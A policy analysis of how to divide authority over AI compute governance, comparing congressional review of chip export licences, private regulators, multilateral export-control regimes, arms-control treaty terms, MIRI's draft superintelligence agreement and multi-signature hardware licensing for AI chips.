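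The AI OVERWATCH Act would copy the formal 30-day review for chips but not the informal one, which would be hard to create by statute. Khawam doubts that the informal system would develop under an administration that opposes the bill. The arms record therefore suggests that Congress would almost never block a chip licence. The review would be more likely to make officials explain their reasons, and some might drop or shrink a sale to avoid a public fight.

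The workload would be manageable. BIS expected about 100 applications a year under its H200 rule, so with a 30-day notice for each, the committees would have about eight under review at any time. But adding 30 days to the 2025 average of 62 would lengthen the licensing process by almost half.

Critics object that congressional review would politicise technical decisions. Few members of Congress can judge whether a buyer's security is adequate, and a member could hold up a licence to get something unrelated, as happened when members tied the sale of F-16s to Turkey to its approval of Sweden's NATO membership. Companies would also lobby over individual licences. When a House committee was about to vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days in very similar words, and two of them made the same typing error. Nobody has established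 who organised the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

The objection would be stronger if chip licensing were mainly technical. The president has already used chip rules in trade talks, and the reported argument in the Oval Office was about China's reaction, not a processor's performance. Review by Congress would involve more politicians in decisions that a few already make, and would make some of those decisions public. Such review would be much harder to defend for routine licences, where specialists still do most of the work.

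Congress has also tried requiring disclosure without giving itself the power to block licences. A 2025 law requires BIS to report licence decisions involving certain Chinese and other foreign companies to two committees, with the first report due in August 2026. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) expected the law to lead to closer scrutiny by BIS and longer processing times. But disclosure comes late. When the House committee published the figure of 879,000 chips in November, the earliest approvals were almost a year old. Quarterly reports would give Congress a better chance to object before most of the chips had shipped.

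### Courts and inspectors general

Courts can do little about chip licences because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, though they can still hear constitutional claims and criminal cases. Even without the exemption, courts would be better at stopping a regulator from being too strict than from being too lenient. A seller that BIS refuses has lost money and could go to court, while a citizen who fears the effects of an approved sale usually has no right to sue.

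Courts would review decisions on domestic licences for training runs or datacenters in the ordinary way unless Congress provided otherwise. That would protect developers from arbitrary refusals and from officials who punish critics. But it would also let a rich developer contest an unfavourable decision for years. Federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024, so Congress should state plainly whether the regulator can change its compute thresholds.

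Inspectors general are more useful against leniency. They work inside a department, can read files the law keeps from the public, and report to both Congress and the department's head. The Davis-Besse and Minerals Management Service reports described favours and pressures that no outsider had been able to document. An inspector general can't reverse a decision, though, and both reports came after the harm. From 2000 to 2007, Congress required the inspectors general of several departments to review export controls every year. Reviving those reviews for AI chips would cost little, and the reviewers could compare all four departments' recommendations with the final licences.

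### Licensed private regulators

Governments can also share the work of regulation with private firms. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues for regulatory markets, an idea Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to work out the tests and technical requirements. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements. A regulator that failed to achieve the government's outcome could lose its licence.

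The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but brokers can't choose a competing regulator. Hadfield wants competition because she thinks it would attract money and skilled people to the science of testing AI, which governments have struggled to develop.

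Competition could also reward leniency. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied millions of car emissions tests in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Private garages passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere the next time. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract customers, but argues that the threat of losing their licence would limit their leniency. She thinks they are probably no more likely to be captured than public officials, and may be less so.

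The threat of revoking a private regulator's licence deters leniency only if the government is likely enough to carry it out. Suppose the licence is worth $200 million to the regulator's owners, and leniency would attract two more developers, each paying $10 million a year. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is more than 10 percent a year. To deter it, the government would have to catch lenient regulators fairly reliably and then close them.

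Both would be difficult in AI. Disasters are rare, so a lenient regulator could have a clean record for years, and the government would need to repeat some of the tests itself. The handful of large developers might support only two or three private regulators, and closing one would leave its customers without a valid approval. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with audit firms. Only four large ones remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and in 2005 the Justice Department settled a criminal case against one of them, KPMG, instead of risking its collapse. Hadfield says the integrity of her system would rest entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators. Repeating tests and assigning developers to regulators at random, as in the Gujarat trial, would help, but random assignment would remove much of the competition she values.

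### How to divide each kind of compute oversight

Authority over export licences for leading chips should be divided the most, because a mistaken approval is hard to undo. Defense and State should both have to approve sales of chips above a set total processing performance (TPP) score. To stop Commerce from blocking tighter controls by doing nothing, any two of the four departments should be able to suspend shipments to a named buyer for 90 days while the government investigates. The suspension should then end unless a majority extends it, so that security agencies can't permanently ban a buyer on suspicion alone. Licences for less capable chips need only one decision-maker and occasional audits.

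A single regulator outside the Commerce Department should decide whether to approve training runs and large datacenters. A second agency could have 30 days to appeal a decision, but no power to veto it. Requiring both agencies to approve would cause more refusals, which would be harder to justify for domestic sites because inspectors can return and correct many errors. Private regulators could help test models if the government checked their work. They would be a poor choice for licensing chip exports because they lack the intelligence reports needed to judge foreign buyers.

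Monitoring is the easiest function to divide. A developer that has to report a training run can send the same report to two agencies with almost no extra work, and neither agency can then suppress it alone. The main drawback is that more people would have access to trade secrets, so each agency should have to log who opens the file. Each agency should also be responsible for examining every report in full, rather than taking turns as the bank supervisors did, because otherwise each may assume that the other has read it.

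## Dividing authority among countries

No country controls the whole supply of AI chips. The leading designer is American, the leading manufacturer is Taiwanese, and the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, is Dutch. Governments that disagree have no higher authority to decide between them, as a president or legislature eventually can when two departments disagree. Countries that want to control chips together have to agree on how they vote, who sits on the governing board and how long the agreement lasts. Those choices do much to determine whether the controls can be changed and whether the strongest members can use them for their own benefit.

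### Unanimity in CoCom and Wassenaar

In 1949, the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members in its last years. Members agreed unanimously on a common list of restricted goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc generally needed the consent of all the others. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused almost all requests to sell listed items to Soviet buyers until 1989, so European and Japanese companies lost sales that their own governments might have allowed.

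Unanimity favours whatever happens when members fail to agree, so a veto can make controls either tighter or looser.

| Decision that needs unanimity | Result if one member objects |
|---|---|
| Adding an item to the list | The group has no control on it |
| Removing an item from the list | The control stays |
| Approving the sale of a listed item (CoCom only) | The sale does not go ahead |

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994 because they no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. They had begun negotiating a successor the previous November, and according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they agreed to keep their restrictions in place until they had one. The successor took until December 1995. The agreement to keep the restrictions worked much like a savings clause, although each government had to honour it on its own.

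The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start and has much less power over its members. As McLoughlin and Fergusson explain, each government makes its own licensing decisions, and the others can't overturn them. A member may sell an item that another member has just refused to sell to the same buyer. This freedom let the United States raise its computer threshold in 2002 without its allies' consent. Members must still agree unanimously to change the common list, and they have often done so on technical questions. In December 2005 they agreed on the formula for computer performance that BIS adopted four months later.

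Unanimity gets harder as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 95 percent chance of supporting a sensible change, independently of the others. A group of 17 would agree to 42 percent of such changes, but Wassenaar, which now has 42 members, would agree to only 12 percent. Allies don't decide independently, so the real figures should be higher. A single member that opposes a whole category of changes is a far greater obstacle than a large membership.

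### Parallel controls since 2022

Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, as SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports. The list has still changed. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. The announced changes did not include AI chips or the machines that make them.

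The other members can't easily remove Russia, because it would not vote for its own expulsion. WorldECR (2024) cites an analysis that sees Russia's membership as a way to keep the group from acting against it. Russia has also blocked new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

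Governments have responded by adopting the same controls separately. In October 2022 the United States alone restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's lithography machines followed in September. During 2024 Britain, France, Canada and others introduced closely matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security encouraged this by letting exporters send many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. In late 2025 the European Union added to its common control list items that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

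When countries impose controls in parallel, none of them has a veto, but the controls take effect at different times. Chinese chip makers had almost a year between the American and Dutch rules to buy ASML's machines, and China's share of the company's machine sales roughly doubled in 2023, although some of that came from old orders. Each government can also drop its controls whenever it likes. The United States approved H200 sales to China in 2025, two years after an ally had restricted equipment at its request.

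The arrangement also gives the United States power it would lack under a unanimity rule. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. When BIS extended the rules asserting that authority in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. An ally could therefore keep control of its licensing by adopting rules that the United States found acceptable.

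The United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the critical chip-making machines, so parallel controls by these three countries are better than waiting for all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. The three should bring each new rule into force on the same date and review the rules together every two years. Otherwise, a government that fears losing sales to the other two will hesitate both to tighten its rules and to admit that a rule no longer works.

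### Reserved seats for the most advanced countries

An organisation can prevent a single country from vetoing decisions by giving them to a board that votes by majority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 countries. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions is not represented among those ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the full membership elects the other 22.

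The reserved seats keep expertise on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board and give the main nuclear powers a reason to accept its decisions, but they don't carry a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against the resolution.

But the countries with seats also choose who counts as advanced, and the formula is very hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved expanding its board to 43 seats, which needed ratification by two-thirds of them. More than 25 years later, too few had ratified it. The IAEA still combines promoting nuclear technology with inspecting it, two duties that the US Congress separated in 1974.

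The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also shares out posts by limiting how long staff can serve, has a 41-member council with two-year terms. Each region has a quota of seats, and 16 of the 41 normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. Those countries face most of the inspections, so they have a strong interest in keeping inspections reasonable, and perhaps light. Substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority of the council. Members can also vote a powerful country off the council, as they did in November 2023, when Russia failed to win a seat for the first time. Russia's partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement have no way to vote it out.

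A compute agency could reserve seats in the same way, but the result would depend heavily on how it measured compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 percent. If a 35-seat board were divided according to those shares, the United States would have 26 seats, China five and all other countries together four. Giving one seat to each of the ten countries with the most compute would prevent that, but the agency would have to decide whether to count compute by location or by ownership. Counting by location would let a country gain a seat by subsidising American datacenters on its territory, while counting by ownership would add most of those datacenters to the American total.

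Neither measure would do much for Taiwan or the Netherlands, whose companies the industry depends on. Taiwan would need a special arrangement in any case. It accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Tying seats to compute would also reward countries for adding the compute that the agency was supposed to limit. One benefit is that a government that wanted a seat would have to declare its chips. The agency could keep most of that benefit and remove the incentive to expand by fixing the reserved seats for six years at a time and giving no credit for chips above an agreed ceiling.

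Voting rules could protect countries that have little compute but share the risks. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote of the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new limits bind even the parties that voted against them. A compute treaty could similarly require a majority of the countries with the most compute and a majority of the rest before raising a threshold. This would let either group block a looser rule without giving any single government a veto.

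### What time limits achieved

Arms control treaties have ended in very different ways, and an end date has been a poor guide to how long they last.

| Agreement | Original term | How it could continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 25 years | By a majority of the parties | Made permanent in 1995 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed 1987 | Unlimited | Automatically | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
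| New START, in force 2011 | Ten years | One extension of up to five years | Expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, agreed 2015 | Limits ending in stages over 25 years | By a new agreement | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. West Germany, Italy and others didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever while their neighbours kept them, so the negotiators settled on 25 years. A conference would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision needed only a majority, so no single country could end the treaty by withholding consent.

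By the 1995 conference more than 100 countries had sponsored an indefinite extension, and the parties adopted it without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and accepted a stronger review process. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of the time limit credit it with these promises. Critics reply that the countries without nuclear weapons gave away their best leverage for commitments they couldn't enforce. The test ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

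Indonesia and several other countries had proposed extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for successive 25-year terms instead of indefinitely, which would have created another deadline in 2020. The treaty's reviews every five years haven't replaced the leverage of a renewal deadline. They work by consensus, and the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement.

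The Iran deal used several expiry dates. UN limits on conventional arms sales ended after five years, and those on missile technology ended after eight. The limit on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was due to ease after about ten years, and the cap on enrichment to end after fifteen. Inspectors could monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years.

Defenders of the deal argued that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits that other countries did not face, and that the temporary limits lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb from a few months to about a year. Opponents, including the Israeli government, said Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then expand its programme legally. President Trump gave the expiry dates as one of his reasons for withdrawing the United States in 2018. He withdrew before the main nuclear limits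 had expired, so the disagreement about them was never settled.

The deal's procedure for restoring sanctions was tested. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that another had seriously broken the deal. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but here they could veto the resolution keeping sanctions lifted, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran.

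Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Their power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October, which gave them a reason to use it before then. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned at the end of September and, according to SIPRI, included the arms embargo. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so the procedure restored the sanctions in law but did not make two of the most important countries enforce them.

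A chip agreement could copy this procedure for permissions that take effect gradually. If several countries agreed to let a buyer rent computing power or receive maintenance for a chip factory, any one of them could restore the restrictions unless a majority voted to keep the permission.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each country to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, the two presidents used the only extension it allowed. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

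Supporters of New START's fixed term say it made the treaty easier for the US Senate to approve and gave both countries a chance to deal with newer weapons, or to bring in China. Opponents say it removed the last limits on the two largest arsenals at a time when a replacement was hardest to negotiate. Both have a point, but Russia had already ended most of the verification three years before the treaty expired. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no expiry date, yet the United States left it over Russian violations, which suggests that unlimited duration wouldn't have saved New START.

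### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, believes that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would most likely kill everyone. The institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the usual American regulatory threshold and about a five-hundredth of the largest run of known size. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. At 30 percent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

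An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run it, led by a director-general whose four-year term the council could renew once. The council could also recall the director-general at any time.

MIRI researchers published an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version spread power more widely under its *Article XIV* and *Article IV*.

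| Decision | Earlier version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing an amendment | Any party, if a third support considering it | The council; other parties may only make recommendations |
| Adopting an amendment | Every party must accept it; if the council recommends it, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance | The council agrees unanimously |
| Changing technical definitions | Technical staff, with a council majority | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes the change |
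| Exempting an activity from the training limits | Two-thirds of the council | The director-general, unless a council member vetoes the exemption |

The earlier version would have been almost impossible to amend, since one small country could have stopped any change. The 2025 draft avoids this by letting two governments rewrite the obligations of all the others. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it can react faster than a larger one and that the two countries would dominate any AI agreement anyway. They also see unanimity as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the rules.

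The draft deals fairly well with urgent changes. The director-general could tighten a training threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The parties would also meet every three years to review the agreement. That interval would be long if the ban on AI research failed to stop better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would after three years match one that originally needed 2.7 × 10^25. The review conference couldn't change the limit, so the technical body would have to act between meetings.

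The two vetoes would cause more trouble in enforcement. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese datacenter, it could ask for a short-notice inspection, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. No country has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule is untested, but it is a much better default than consensus.

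The council would also review any cyber or military attack by a member to stop a superintelligence project. Finding the attack unjustified would require consensus, so the attacker could block the finding. Other countries would have no vote. The two powers could also agree to approve exemptions for each other's projects. Aubert and Laffont warn about this kind of collusion between regulators, and here no higher authority could punish it. Scher and colleagues allow for more council members, which would make such deals harder, but each new member would also have a veto.

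### Ending a ban, or leaving it

The MIRI draft would last indefinitely. A country could withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from older treaties. The conditions for leaving are much stricter than in those treaties. Before leaving, the country would have to give up its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. After it left, other countries could still attack facilities they believed it was using to develop superintelligence.

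Such conditions are understandable, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. But a government would have little practical freedom to leave if it first had to destroy an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It might also refuse to sign, or break the treaty openly instead of withdrawing.

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think may take decades. They suggest evidence that would justify lifting it, including years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). The treaty text doesn't require anyone to assess that evidence by a set date. If the United States concluded that the conditions had been met and China disagreed, the ban would stay in force.

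Other proposals give less detail on these points. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The plan's summary describes national laws first, then international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between countries, and finally research into AI that people can control. The 20 years are a goal, not a sunset clause, and the summary contains no voting, amendment or withdrawal rules. The plan would need all three, because members' interests could change a great deal over 20 years. A country that imports its best chips has a strong reason to stay in an agreement that gives it access to them, but much less reason once it can make its own.

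Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less drastic treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold under the supervision of a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause work they considered too dangerous. Because the institutes would decide about particular projects, each restriction would be easier to lift. However, companies have most reason to try to capture regulators with this kind of case-by-case discretion.

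### The danger of a permanent authority

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary ban could become permanent through extensions. He gives the example of Germany, which ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and eventually closed all its reactors.

The German case supports him only in part. Parliament voted for the reactor closures by a large majority in June 2011, so the policy lasted at first because people wanted it. By the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, polls found that most Germans opposed the decision, but operators had spent years preparing for closure, and reversing course would have been slow and expensive. An AI ban could also become difficult to reverse as researchers changed careers and chip factories closed.

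A ban would also create groups with an interest in keeping it. Countries behind in AI would benefit from stopping the leaders. The MIRI draft would let people keep using models trained before the ban, so the companies that owned the most capable ones would be safe from new competitors. Stigler would have expected these companies to defend the treaty. Openly released models would weaken their advantage, because anyone could run them within the compute limits.

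*AI pause will likely backfire* raises a more serious objection, that a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. An authority that knew where every large group of chips was, and could shut them down, might use that power to keep itself or its sponsors in charge. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring but argue that the current AI race is more dangerous. They say that whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power.

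This reply's strength depends on whether superintelligence is close and how long the authority would last. A ten-year ban that prevented such a concentration of power could justify a good deal of intrusive monitoring. The case is weaker for an authority that continued for decades after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But their own draft gives only two countries a vote, which weakens multilateral control, and it keeps most test results secret.

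*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes guarding against abuse by giving every participating country and an international compute agency the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work. No single authority could then seize control quietly. But this would multiply the risk of a mistaken or hostile shutdown. If each of 40 countries had a 1 percent chance a year of causing one, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 33 percent.

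A fixed term that members can renew by majority vote, as in the original Non-Proliferation Treaty, would protect better against permanence. The treaty could last 15 years at first, and its members would then vote on whether to renew it for ten years at a time. Renewal would need a majority of the countries with large amounts of compute and a majority of the rest, so no single government could end the ban by refusing its consent or keep it going alone. The United States and China might insist on vetoes over new obligations, and a treaty without those two countries would be worth little. But they should not have vetoes over inspections of their own sites.

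The treaty also needs a safe fallback in case its members fail to renew the ban on large training runs. The duties to declare chips and admit inspectors should continue for at least another five years, so that governments could see who was starting a large training run and respond before it finished. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a route to its agreement that begins with this kind of transparency, including advance notice between the United States and China of major training runs, and the same measures would be just as useful if the ban lapsed.

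## Expiry dates and shared control built into chips

Once a seller has delivered a chip, an ordinary export licence gives the government little control over it. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to build controls into the chip itself, so that it reports its location or works only while it has a valid permission. But these controls could outlast the reasons for them, because repealing a law doesn't change the chips already in use.

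### What exists at the end of 2026

Location checking already exists as software. Nvidia introduced a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and customers use it on more than 100,000 datacenter chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the company said on 30 November 2026 that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually show which country a chip is in but not who is using it, so a Chinese company could still rent a chip that had never left Malaysia.

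An operating licence is a digital permission, signed with a secret key, that would let a particular chip run until a set date or perform a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count what it has used, and stop or slow down when the licence runs out, until it receives a new one. In the design described in *Resourced Authority* (2026), the chip needs no network connection to do this.

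For example, an H100 running at 30 percent of its maximum speed performs about 7.7 × 10^20 operations in 30 days. If each licence covered that many operations, a company with 40,000 H100s would need four licences per chip to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. Whoever signed the licences could stop the run at each renewal.

Operating licences that could withstand a determined government exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, rates software location checks as feasible in the near term but finds that hardware-enforced licences and off-switches still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update (a change to a chip's built-in software) might add licences to current chips, but describes this approach as very unlikely to be secure against a state.

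### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. According to Faisal, by early December 2026 its leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, Senator Cotton's tracking proposal, in the annual defence bill but had not yet released the final text.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Commerce could choose the mechanism, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online. It would also have to make a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. These provisions would not disable the chips.

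Commerce would have two years after enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, then another two years after finishing the assessment to require them. If the president signed the Act in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030. The May 2025 version had a faster timeline and would have required Commerce to adopt the mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the March version only allows it to. Rehman thinks the new deadlines are far too long.

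Chip makers have mainly objected that the technology isn't ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia later decided to require its own location software, which supports Foster's account, at least for simple checks.

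A bigger gap in the Act is that Commerce might be able to treat operating licences as one of the stronger mechanisms and require them without another vote in Congress. The final text should specify whether a mechanism may disable a chip. If it may, Congress should set an expiry date for that power.

### How hardware can entrench a rule

The people who sign operating licences would have more freedom than most regulators. BIS has to publish a notice when it changes a chip rule, but signers could halve the number of operations the next licence allows, or refuse to renew one company's licences, and outsiders might never find out. *Resourced Authority* therefore calls the signing key the "locus of governance authority".

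*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an update can also change how a chip accepts later updates. Anyone who controlled the update process once could make their own approval compulsory for later updates for as long as the chip lasted.

Repealing the law might not undo this. Suppose operators replace a fifth of their chips each year, and a law requires new chips to be built so that they need a licence. If the legislature repeals the law after three years, about 60 percent of the chips in use will still need licences. The newest will need them for another five years, until they are replaced, unless someone signs an update removing the requirement. A legislature can order its own agency to sign that update, but not a foreign government or an international body.

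### What should happen when a licence expires

Designers can make a chip stop when its licence expires, or make it unrestricted.

| Event | Chip that stops at expiry | Chip that becomes unrestricted at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| The signers disagree about renewal | Lawful users lose their computing power | The restrictions end |
| The government abolishes the signing body without replacing it | Every chip stops | Owners keep working chips |
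| A signer wants an unrelated concession | It can threaten a shutdown | It can threaten to let the restrictions end |

A chip that stops working when its authorisation expires favours the people who sign renewals. At $2 an hour per chip, 40,000 idle H100s would cost their operator about $1.9 million a day, so even a short delay in signing would give the signers a great deal of bargaining power. This design also lets them make updates compulsory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) values the design as a "controllable pause button" for AI development.

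A chip that becomes unrestricted when its term expires favours its owner and anyone who gains from delay. To keep the restrictions, the signers have to agree on an extension before the term ends, and an operator could refuse to install it. This design therefore works best with one long term fixed at the time of sale.

Five years would be a reasonable term. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a buyer could get about seven times as much computing power for the same money by then. The old chips would still matter, though, because better algorithms would let them train more capable models than they could when new.

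For leading chips sold to risky buyers, it would be better if an expired licence left the chip working at reduced performance, or only in small groups. The buyer could keep running ordinary services but couldn't start a very large training run. The restrictions should still end after five years unless the signers had a specific reason to extend them, and the chip would need to be able to accept that extension without the owner's consent.

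### Requiring several signatures

A chip can refuse any licence or update that lacks signatures from at least m of n authorised parties. Suppose five parties hold keys and three must sign. If each is independently captured with probability 0.1, the chance that at least three are captured, and could together pass a harmful update, is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent.

If each signer instead has a 10 percent chance of refusing a useful update, the chance that at least three approve it is about 99 percent. Three of five is better than a single signer on both counts. Requiring more signatures protects further against capture but soon makes useful updates much harder to pass.

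| Signatures required | Chance that captured signers can pass a harmful update | Chance that a useful update passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

These figures depend on the signers being independent. If three or more of the five answer to one government, that government can pass an update alone. With a 10 percent chance that the government itself is captured, the risk returns to 10 percent, and the chance of passing a useful update falls to 90 percent. If only two answer to it, a harmful update needs either the government and at least one of the other three signers, or all three of the others. The risk is then

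0.1 × (1 − 0.9³) + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

Giving keys to five American agencies would therefore do little to stop a president from misusing them, especially now that the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies at will. Keys held by the United States and four other governments would be safer if those governments decided independently. The United States would probably insist that its own signature be one of the three required. Under that rule, and with the same probabilities, captured signers could pass a harmful update 0.5 percent of the time, and a useful update would pass 90 percent of the time.

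If three of five signers can rewrite the approval rule, and the 0.9 percent risk applies independently each year, the chance of a takeover within ten years is about 8 percent. Requiring four signatures to change the approval rule would cut that chance to about 0.5 percent, while ordinary updates could still pass with three.

### Who should hold the update rights

The most detailed work on sharing this power concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or block uses that broke agreed rules. Authorised parties could update those rules after the chip was in use.

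*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes enforcing the same rules on every user from giving someone discretion to restrict or shut down a particular user's chips. Such discretion would be useful against a smuggler, but common rules are harder to corrupt and safer for most purposes.

Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring either consensus or a supermajority of the approving parties to change the rules, and they see consensus as protection against abuse. Each update would expire after a limited time, so that every chip had to move to the current rules. If the parties couldn't agree on a replacement, the chips could lock, and a few approvers could use that threat to pressure the rest. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider ways to extend the old rules during a dispute. They also propose a baseline set of rules that would serve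 as both a fallback and a bill of rights.

A simple majority should be able to extend the existing rules unchanged for up to a year, so a minority couldn't shut down the chips. New rules would need more votes, which would prevent a bare majority from rewriting the agreement.

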